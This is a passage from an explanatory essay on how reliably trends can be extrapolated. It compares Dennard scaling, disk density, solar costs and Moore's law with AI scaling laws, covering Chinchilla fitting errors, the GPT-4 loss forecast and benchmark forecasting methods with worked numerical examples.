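So each generation had twice as many transistors and a faster clock, and ran no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

It depends on the voltage. The energy per switch is proportional to the gate's capacitance, which falls by $\kappa$, times the square of the voltage, which accounts for the other $\kappa^2$. If the voltage stays where it is, the sum changes to

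$$\kappa^2 \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{\kappa} = \kappa^2 \approx 2$$

and the heat doubles with every generation. Air can cool a chip of up to about 130 watts, so designers had little room for that.

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current even when they are off. Lowering the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, increases this leakage exponentially, at a rate that depends on temperature rather than the transistor's size. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation, which Kahng's figures date to 2001, the year of Gelsinger's forecast.

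Designers had also been raising clock speed by having chips do less work in each step. According to Kahng, this contributed about half of each generation's doubling, but it too was near a practical limit because every step has a fixed overhead. It made chips hotter, because clock speed rose by more than Dennard's rules allowed.

#### The headline trend continued

Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* found that they were still growing exponentially in 2018, when the largest processor had 19 billion. But most users cared about how fast their programs ran. The National Research Council found that the speed of a program doing one thing at a time had grown by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and more slowly after that. Manufacturers used the extra transistors for additional cores, which only help programs that can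 divide up their work. Neural networks divide very well, so AI developers kept much of the benefit that users of ordinary software lost, and the two groups can therefore disagree about whether the trend continued.

The leakage problem was known as early as 1974, when Dennard's paper mentioned it. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes a textbook whose 1995 and 2003 editions both said of power consumption that "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner". Gelsinger's own paper showed that business as usual would require impossible amounts of power.

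He had reasons for optimism, though. In 1989 Intel had extrapolated 20 years of data to predict a 250 megahertz chip for 2000, which was much too low. And the industry had survived a power crisis in the 1980s by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that used roughly a tenth of the power. CMOS had existed since 1963, so it was available when the old circuits got too hot. In 2001 the industry had no similar replacement.

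Engineers did solve a related problem. The insulating layer in each transistor leaks when it is less than about seven atoms thick, and The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes how manufacturers redesigned the layer with new materials in 2007. Specialists had known about both kinds of leakage for years but couldn't tell which one engineers would be able to fix.

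### Disks, solar panels and reactors

The trend for hard disks broke in a similar way. In *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed that the number of bits per unit of disk area would keep growing by about 40% a year. Mark Kryder was a former chief technology officer of Seagate, the largest maker of hard drives. On that assumption, they projected that a two-disk laptop drive in 2020 would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40, or $1 per terabyte. Hard drives actually cost $13.60 per terabyte in 2022, and the largest hard drive of any kind in October 2024 held 32 terabytes, according to IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60 terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024).

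The trend broke almost immediately. *The medium term prospects for long term* (DSHR's Blog, 2016) dates the slowdown to 2010 and puts the cost per byte in 2014 at more than seven times what the old trend implied. In 2014 a laptop disk held about 500 gigabytes, according to figures from The Register (2014), while the projection for 2020 was 20 terabytes. To reach that, capacity would have had to grow about 85% a year for six years.

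Each bit on a disk is a small patch of magnetised material. As the patch shrinks, ordinary heat can flip its magnetisation, and materials that resist this need a stronger magnetic field to write on. Manufacturers planned to get around this by heating the spot with a laser or using microwaves while writing. But DSHR's Blog (2020) found that neither method had yet affected the mass market, and that for about four years smaller bits had contributed nothing to the fall in cost.

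Kryder and Kim presented the 40% as an assumption, so calling it a failed prediction is a little harsh. However, they assumed that disk makers would overcome their technical limits and didn't assume the same for flash memory, the rival technology. They expected flash to hit its limits before 2020, according to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study. Flash makers kept making progress by stacking memory cells in layers.

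Solar modules are the clearest case of a trend that held. Their price has so far stayed close to Farmer and Lafond's forecast. After inflation, a watt of capacity cost more than 2,000 times as much in 1956 as in 2013. Manufacturers make very large numbers of nearly identical modules, so an improvement to the process soon saves money. They can also cut costs in many ways, such as by using thinner wafers, making better cells or building bigger plants. Here too, the headline measure overstates the benefit, because the rest of a solar installation has become cheaper more slowly than the modules.

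The cost of US nuclear power roughly doubled or tripled over the decades in which forecasters kept underestimating it by a factor of three, so there was no falling trend to extend. The usual explanation is that utilities built reactors as large, slow projects, often to different designs and under changing rules, so builders had few chances to apply what they had learned. The forecasts stayed far too low for decades, which also suggests that forecasters weren't checking their earlier ones against actual costs.

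AI development resembles both the technologies whose trends held and those whose trends broke. Like reactors, the largest training runs are few and expensive, and each uses a somewhat new recipe. But developers can test changes to the recipe cheaply on small models, while reactor builders had no comparable way to test changes to their designs.

### Trends that industries make come true

Moore's law may have held partly because people believed in it. In 1965, Gordon Moore first forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, from about 60 to about 65,000, and he was right. In 1975 he predicted that the number would double every year for five more years, then every two years. The slowdown came immediately, so by 1980 his forecast would have been too high by a factor of almost six.

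Moore's explanation in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) is "I knew too much." Intel was developing very dense memory chips that he expected to keep the trend going, but radiation from the packaging material erased their contents, and the company abandoned them. AI companies also forecast with inside knowledge of unreleased products, which helps only if the products work.

Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law looks like one accurate prediction only because people kept revising it. The doubling time changed from one year to two, and popular versions now have performance doubling every 18 months. The chips used to track the trend also changed. In the late 1970s they were memory chips, which were denser than processors. Mollick also describes a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies turned the law's predictions into production goals.

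Moore agrees about the goals, writing that the industry didn't plan its pace at first but then recognised the pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. Companies later began introducing a new generation every two years instead of every three, hoping to get ahead of their competitors, and the trend sped up. An early US roadmap in the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* had set a target of 0.18 micrometres for the smallest feature in 2001, but the industry reached 0.13.

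A shared target is useful because no chipmaker can build the next generation of chips alone. Each needs new machines and materials from suppliers, who will invest only if they expect customers to be ready. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap. Kahng, who chaired its design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. A requirement with no known solution was called a "red brick".

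But the same roadmap also set targets for clock speed, and the same companies, with the same coordination and money, missed those by a wide margin while meeting the density targets. This seems to me the best evidence that a target can organise investment in something physics allows but can't overcome physical limits. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* similarly argues that the prophecy could fulfil itself largely because transistors get better as they shrink.

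Funding also affected which trends held. Fanatical Futurist's *The death and rebirth of Moore's law* (2016) describes a cycle in which chip sales paid for better factories, which made cheaper chips, which raised sales further. AI has a similar cycle, except that much of the money comes before the sales. Investors pay for larger training runs because they expect better models, and the better models then give them reason to keep expecting improvement.

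A smooth AI trend therefore partly reflects steadily rising spending, and it can't show that the spending will continue. If investors lost confidence, the trend could slow without any technical failure, probably at several companies at once, since they depend on similar investors and suppliers. Competition could also speed up the trend, as it did for chips when chipmakers shortened their cycle.

It is useful to distinguish a company's predictions from its plans. Chips already ordered and data centres under construction are good evidence of how much computing power will be available over the next year or two, but little evidence about the years after that. A company that expects scaling to continue for longer could publish a list of the problems it doesn't yet know how to solve, like the "red bricks" in the semiconductor industry's roadmap.

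### Five conditions to check

These cases suggest five conditions. The conditions come from a handful of trends whose outcomes are already known, so they are an untested checklist.

| Condition | Trends that held (transistors, solar) | Trends that broke (clock speed, disks) | AI scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable measure | Solar yes; transistors only partly | Yes | Loss on a fixed text yes; benchmarks mostly no |
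| Input that can keep growing | Yes | Clock speed no (heat); disks unclear | For a few years at a fast pace |
| Several independent routes to improvement | Yes | Clock speed had two, both nearly used up; disks relied mainly on smaller bits | Several, but all use computing power |
| Record longer than the forecast horizon | Yes | Yes | Only for short forecasts |
| No known limit nearby | Limits known, with ways around them | Limits known, with replacements missing or late | Unknown |

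Judged by this list, AI scaling forecasts are strongest for pretraining loss a year or two ahead and weakest for benchmark scores five or more years ahead.

The trend in clock speed broke even though the measure had an exact definition and decades of data, so a stable measure and a long record don't distinguish the trends that held from those that broke. Those two conditions make it possible to estimate the error range and notice when a prediction is wrong, but the other three are better indicators of whether the trend will last.

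A simple way to check a forecast is to extend its inputs, as well as its result, to the forecast date. Moore wrote that wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, would keep growing as fast as chips. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000, when the largest wafers were actually about 12 inches. Gelsinger's power figures failed the same check.

Suppose that AI training compute grows fourfold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Spending on the largest training run must then rise about 2.8-fold a year, from $1 billion to $8 billion in two years and about $180 billion in five. Two more years at that pace look feasible, but five would strain even the largest companies. Slower growth could continue for longer.

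A trend can survive the loss of one source of improvement if it has others. In 1975, Moore attributed the growth in the number of components per chip to larger chips, finer features and cleverer design. Cleverer design had supplied nearly half of that growth and was running out, but its loss only slowed the trend. AI looks fairly strong in this respect. OpenAI, for example, kept improving its models through post-training while pretraining loss was flat. But a shortage of chips or money could stop both pretraining and reinforcement learning, just as heat stopped both ways of raising clock speed.

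Specialists usually know about a limit long before it matters, so knowing that one exists does little to help predict when progress will slow. It is more useful to ask whether a replacement already works. CMOS was two decades old when the chip industry needed it. New insulating materials for transistors took from the mid-1990s to 2007 to reach the market, and new ways of writing data to hard disks were still behind schedule in 2020. In AI, pretraining loss has a floor, but nobody knows where it is, and the supply of text written by people is finite. Reinforcement learning is already in wide use, which puts AI developers in a better position than disk makers were in 2009, but nobody yet knows how much it can improve models.

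## Forecasting training loss from smaller runs

Pretraining loss meets the conditions for a reliable forecast better than any other AI measure, so if any measure scales predictably, pretraining loss should.

### How a loss forecast works

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study usually called "Chinchilla" after the model it introduced:

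$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the lowest possible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

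A forecast takes four steps:

1. Fix the recipe: the model's design, the mix of training text, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the rules for changing its settings with model size.
2. Train many small models with different $N$ and $D$, and record each one's final loss on held-out text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400, mostly far smaller than Chinchilla.
3. Search for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses.
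4. Put the planned model's $N$ and $D$ into the formula.

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a compute budget $C$ fixes the product of $N$ and $D$ but not the split between them. The model size that minimises loss for a given $C$ grows as $C^a$, where $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. With the best split at every budget, loss falls towards a floor as a power law in compute, with exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

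#### A worked example

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data. They obtained a floor of $E = 1.8172$, a size penalty with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$, and a data penalty with $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, each penalty is about 0.36, so the loss is 2.53. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 4,900 times as much compute. The penalties shrink to 0.081 and 0.075, and the forecast loss is 1.97.

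Most of that 1.97 is a floor that more compute can't lower, so an error stated as a percentage of the total loss looks smaller than it is. With a compute exponent of about 0.18, a forecast that misses Chinchilla's loss by 1% is off by about as much as the loss would change if compute were doubled or halved.

### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss is the best-known public test of this method on a very large model. OpenAI fitted $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $c$ is the floor and $b$ is negative, to models trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. It measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

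OpenAI called the result highly accurate but published only a chart, without an error figure or the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its training compute, its hardware, and how it built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the fit or calculate how much compute the remaining error corresponds to.

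The result is still impressive because, across a 10,000-fold gap, an error of only 0.01 in the exponent would change the predicted excess loss by about 10%. But it is one success, reported by the company that made the forecast, and outsiders don't know whether other forecasts failed. OpenAI had also worked to make its training predictable. Tuning such a large run by trial and error was impractical, so the company built infrastructure and optimization methods that behaved consistently at different scales. A developer without such methods should expect larger errors.

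### How the fits go wrong

#### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The two most influential scaling studies reached different conclusions about how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as $C^{0.50}$. If compute increases a thousandfold, Kaplan's rule gives a model almost five times as large as Hoffmann's, trained on correspondingly less data.

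Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had 280 billion parameters but only about 300 billion tokens of training data. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute and performed better. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and implies that a smaller model trained on more data could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. Kaplan's rule had influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so the mistake was probably expensive. The two studies disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and data, but both found that more compute lowers the loss.

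In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace much of the gap to how Kaplan counted parameters. He left out the embedding layers, which convert tokens into numbers and hold a large share of a small model's parameters. When they simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's counting method and his smaller models, they got an exponent close to his.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced the disagreement with real training runs, more than 900 in total. They started from Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time. Their target was 0.88, the exponent Kaplan obtained before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). The results for one of their two datasets were:

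| Set-up | Exponent $a$ | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and it rises gradually during an opening period called warm-up. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which for the smallest was at least as long as the best total training run. Small models were also most affected by leaving the last layer out of the compute count, which omitted about 90% of the compute for the smallest and 10% for the largest. Because these errors distort the results for small models more than for large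 ones, they change the slope of the fitted line. Correcting the way the learning rate falls during training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, made little difference.

In the first row, the points lay almost exactly on a line ($R^2 = 0.999$) and the interval was narrow, yet it was far from 0.5. A narrow interval shows that the runs follow the line closely, but it doesn't rule out a set-up mistake that affects all of them.

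#### Errors in the fitting itself

The Chinchilla paper also overstated the precision of its own formula. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent $a$ in three ways and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the estimate based on the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart and repeated the fit. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, roughly fifty times as wide as the original. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500.

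The fitting program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The researchers estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of the data, but each refit also stopped close to where it began, so the answers hardly varied. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this explanation. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later put the interval's width at about 0.045. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut.

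The original constants were $E = 1.6934$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$. Putting both sets into the formula shows how the error grows with scale:

| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Loss, refitted constants | Loss, original constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4,900 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
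| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 490,000 | 1.89 | 1.81 |

For the small model, the two forecasts agree to within 0.001. For Chinchilla, they differ by 0.05. By the refitted formula, reducing the loss by that much, from 1.97 to 1.92, would take ten times Chinchilla's compute.

Even rounding a fitted exponent can change the forecast. The Chinchilla paper printed $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the forecast loss for a model of Chinchilla's size by about 0.02. Nearly doubling the compute would change the loss by the same amount.

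Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* lists later studies that used the faulty constants to weigh training costs against running costs and to estimate carbon footprints. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) noted that for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's results gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another. The 40 billion figure came from the faulty fit. The refitted constants give about 70 billion, so most of the apparent difference between the datasets disappears.

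Weng built an interactive simulation to show how sensitive these fits are. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), a Chinese summary of Weng's article, readers can change the noise in the losses, the number of decimal places and the range of the fit, and see small changes produce very different extrapolations. A simulation can show that such errors are possible, but not how large they are in a particular company's fit.

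A better check is to fit a formula without the largest runs, then use it to predict their losses. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, did this with Hoffmann's data. The Chinchilla formula described the full dataset well. When they fitted it only to smaller runs, with a 50-fold gap in compute between those and the runs being predicted, its predictions got worse, and wider gaps made them worse still. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for batch size, did better in their experiments at gaps of up to 1,000-fold. But their largest runs used only about one ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and nobody has publicly tested the formula on a model of commercial size.

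Outsiders can rarely run such checks. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that most omit details needed to reproduce their results.

#### When fresh data runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. If a developer has 5 trillion suitable tokens and uses each once, the data penalty stays at about 0.047, and the refitted formula predicts a loss of at least 1.86 for a model of any size.

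Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each repetition. According to DeepTech深科技, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the value of repeated tokens declines exponentially, and a 2026 study by Lovelace and colleagues found that larger models are more sensitive to repetition. Stronger regularization, which limits how much a model memorizes its training text, partly offsets the harm from repetition.

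These changes can greatly alter the model size that a scaling law predicts is best. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with an added penalty for overfitting and a term for combining several models. For 5 trillion tokens and $10^{29}$ operations, the formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule. This is a much longer extrapolation than the paper's reported test of its rule for training settings, which still worked well at 16 times the compute used to fit it. A company that plans to repeat data needs a forecast based on runs that also repeated it.

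### When the recipe changes

A scaling law describes one training recipe, and not every recipe scales. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that for a recipe to scale, the data must continue to contain rarer and harder patterns to learn, the model must be able to represent them, and the optimizer must remain stable, which some simple optimizers do not.

Companies also change how they build each new model, and the benefit of a change can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The old design might need 1.1 times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts training run of $10^{20}$ operations, but four times the compute to match one of $10^{25}$.

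A small difference in exponents is enough to produce this. Suppose both recipes have the same floor, and their excess losses are $k_1C^{-b_1}$ for the old one and $k_2C^{-b_2}$ for the new one. The old recipe then needs $g$ times as much compute to match the new one, where

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/b_1} C^{\,b_2/b_1 - 1}$$

If the exponents are equal, $g$ is the same at every scale. For Davidson's numbers to hold, $b_2$ must be about 11% larger than $b_1$, for example 0.198 instead of 0.178. On the same curve, the new design would be worse than the old one at $10^{18}$ operations, so a developer who tested it only there would reject it.

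Improvements can also shrink with scale. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up and tuned the batch size and learning rate, the loss fell substantially for small models but only slightly for larger ones. A forecast that assumes a large model will gain as much as a small one can therefore be too optimistic, and a forecast that ignores a scale-dependent improvement will be too pessimistic.

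Researchers disagree about how common scale-dependent improvements have been. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to past results and found that changes in the exponents had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concluded that gains have depended strongly on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their evidence as conclusive and adds that researchers may have found scale-dependent algorithms because they were working with ever more compute. The 2024 analysis may have missed the effect, since recipes and compute improved together and their contributions are hard to separate statistically.

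Davidson suggests training the new recipe with the previous model's compute and comparing the result with the previous model. Companies could publish this comparison for each new model to show how much of the improvement depended on the larger run.

### How far to trust a loss forecast

Forecasts of pretraining loss deserve considerable trust if the training recipe stays the same and there is enough fresh data. OpenAI's result suggests that a careful developer can forecast loss accurately across a 10,000-fold gap in compute. Too little has been published to say how often such forecasts fail, and the Chinchilla case shows that a respected team can publish an error equivalent to a factor of ten in compute. If the recipe changes, the forecast also depends on judging how the changes will behave at a scale where nobody has tried them.

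A company that makes this claim should be able to answer these questions:

- How much more compute will the planned model use than the largest run in the fit?
- What has changed in the recipe since those runs, and at what scale did the company test each change?
- Will the planned run repeat training data, and did the small runs repeat it to the same degree?
- When did the company record the forecast, and what range did it give?
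- How large was the error in its last forecast, expressed as a multiple of compute?
- If the company hides its largest completed runs and refits the formula, how well does it predict them?

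## Forecasting benchmark scores from smaller models

Even an accurate loss forecast has to be converted into a benchmark score, and this step introduces most of the error. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but a score can't go far below the level of guessing or above 100%, and most of its rise can happen over a narrow range of loss. Small models often score no better than guessing, which leaves very little to extrapolate from. Researchers have tried several methods for dealing with this, with errors from under one percentage point to almost 90.

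### Two-step forecasts

A common method first forecasts a loss from the size of the training run, then converts the loss into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe for this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which took about 80 and 200 times as much compute to train as the largest ladder model.

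They replaced ordinary pretraining loss with a "task loss", which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. To forecast it, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the ladder models' task losses. To turn the task loss $L$ into a score, they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\,k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is roughly the score from guessing, $a$ is the gap between that score and the top of the curve, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between the two, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. They fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, copies of the ladder models saved during training.

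#### A worked example

The constants here are invented. Suppose each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and the small runs follow

$$L(C) = 0.4 + 0.8\,C^{-0.15}$$

where $C$ is compute as a multiple of the largest small run. That run has a task loss of 1.2. With 100 times the compute, $C^{-0.15}$ is about 0.5 and the forecast loss is 0.80.

If the sigmoid has $b = 0.25$, $a = 0.75$, $k = 10$ and $L_0 = 0.8$, the largest of the small models scores 26% and the forecast for the large model is 62.5%.

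If the large model's loss turns out to be 0.76 instead of 0.80, the model scores 70%. If the loss is 0.84, the model scores 55%. A 5% error in the loss therefore produces an error of seven or eight points in the score. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is $ka/4$, or about 1.9 points for every 0.01 of loss. At a loss of 1.2 or 0.5, the same 5% error would change the score by only about one point. Errors of this size are realistic, since Bhagia and colleagues' task-loss forecasts missed by 5.2% on average for the smaller target model and 6.6% for the larger.

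The sigmoid itself may also be wrong. With $k = 8$ and $L_0 = 0.7$, the largest of the small models still scores 26%, and the weaker models' scores change by only about 0.1 percentage points. But the forecast for the large model drops from 62.5% to 48%. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck alone moves a score near 26% by about 1.4 points, so we can't tell from the small models' scores which curve is right.

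#### How well two-step forecasts have done

For the 13-billion-parameter model, Bhagia and colleagues obtained these results:

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 77.6 | 74.1 |
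| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7 | 63.8 |

Four forecasts are within about two points of the actual scores, and the two for ARC are 10 and 11 points too low. Both steps contributed to the ARC errors, since the forecast loss was too high and the sigmoid gave too low a score for any given loss. Bhagia and colleagues had dropped two benchmarks on which the ladder models didn't improve steadily, so these eight are a slightly favourable sample.

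Meta did better on ARC-Challenge with the same method. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute and only slightly underestimated the largest Llama 3 model's score. But Meta fitted the sigmoid partly to Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than its small runs and probably helped locate the steep part of the curve. Older models can't help in this way on a new benchmark where they all score near zero.

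### Direct forecasts from compute

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results by fitting a power law in compute directly to the average log pass rate, without first predicting the loss. The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method works only for problems that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally. That is presumably why OpenAI left out the hardest problems, where a new ability would show up. OpenAI gave no figure for the forecast's error, and its chart shows only one of the six difficulty groups into which it sorted the remaining problems.

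At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a similar law for whole benchmarks:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a model's $Q$ is 40%, ten times the compute raises $Q$ to 56%, and a hundred times raises it to 69%.

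The law assumes a fixed ratio of training data to model size, here 20 tokens per parameter, because this ratio also affects a model's quality. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Its predictions were off by 2.0 points on average across 12 benchmarks, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school maths problems). A version with separate terms for model size and data was about as accurate at other ratios.

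They also compared direct and two-step forecasts on their own data. The direct forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger misses to errors that compound from one step to the next. That may be only part of the explanation, because the two-step versions also fitted the smaller runs less closely on average.

The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. A more flexible formula did slightly worse than the simple law overall but better on 6 of the 12 benchmarks. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to transformed accuracy scores and reports that the result is similar to a sigmoid.

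### Averages and single tasks

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues forecast the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tasks, using smaller runs that together took a twentieth of its training compute. They did this for three training datasets, and the forecasts missed by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% of the actual error rate. That range is a better guide to the method's accuracy than the 0.05% figure people remember.

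Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag they were off by 26%, 80% and 82% of the actual error rate, and on ARC-Easy by 5% to 29%.

The average is easier to forecast because some of the tasks' deviations from a smooth trend cancel out. If each task's deviation has standard deviation $s$, and any two tasks have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average over $n$ tasks is

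$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Suppose the forecast error on each task has standard deviation $s$. The error in the average over 17 tasks then has a standard deviation of about a quarter of $s$ if the task errors are independent. This rises to almost three quarters of $s$ if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Averaging therefore reduces the noise specific to each task, but it does little to reduce the error from a change that moves all the scores together, such as a new training recipe.

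Forecasting even the average benchmark score requires fairly large models in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues removed their largest one, the compute gap grew from about 20-fold to 240-fold, and the lowest of their three forecast errors rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. By contrast, their forecasts of loss were within 0.7% at a 300-fold gap.

David Owen of Epoch AI found a similar contrast in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), which used published models from several developers. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and by about 18 for single tasks. A forecast of the average is probably enough for an investor who wants a rough idea of the next model's overall strength, but it doesn't show whether that model will be able to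 do a particular dangerous task.

### Forecasts from many public models

Developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute, which adds error to a fit like Owen's. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by measuring capability directly. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that three composite scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, with one alone accounting for nearly 80%.

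Their method has two equations. Within a family $f$, the composite scores $S$ rise with the logarithm of compute, and the log-odds of success on a new task depend on $S$:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{Q}{1-Q} \approx \beta^{\top} S + \alpha$$

Only $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, so models from every developer can help to estimate $\beta$ and $\alpha$.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the method to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They publicly registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up well, even on tasks that other researchers had called unpredictable. The method's predictions were also close to GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, which require a series of actions. However, the agent tests covered only GPT-4's scores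 on both collections and Claude 2's score on one.

These tests predicted the stronger models' other scores from their actual scores on the standard benchmarks, so the models already had to exist. Forecasting an untrained model's scores also requires extrapolating $S$ from compute, and a new training recipe may behave like a new model family.

### How many tasks are predictable?

The strongest challenge to benchmark forecasting is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). It classified all 46 tasks in the data of Gadre and colleagues, including those left out of the selection of 17. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that closely followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss. Of the other 28, nine had no trend, seven were too noisy, six changed direction, four got worse with scale and two improved abruptly.

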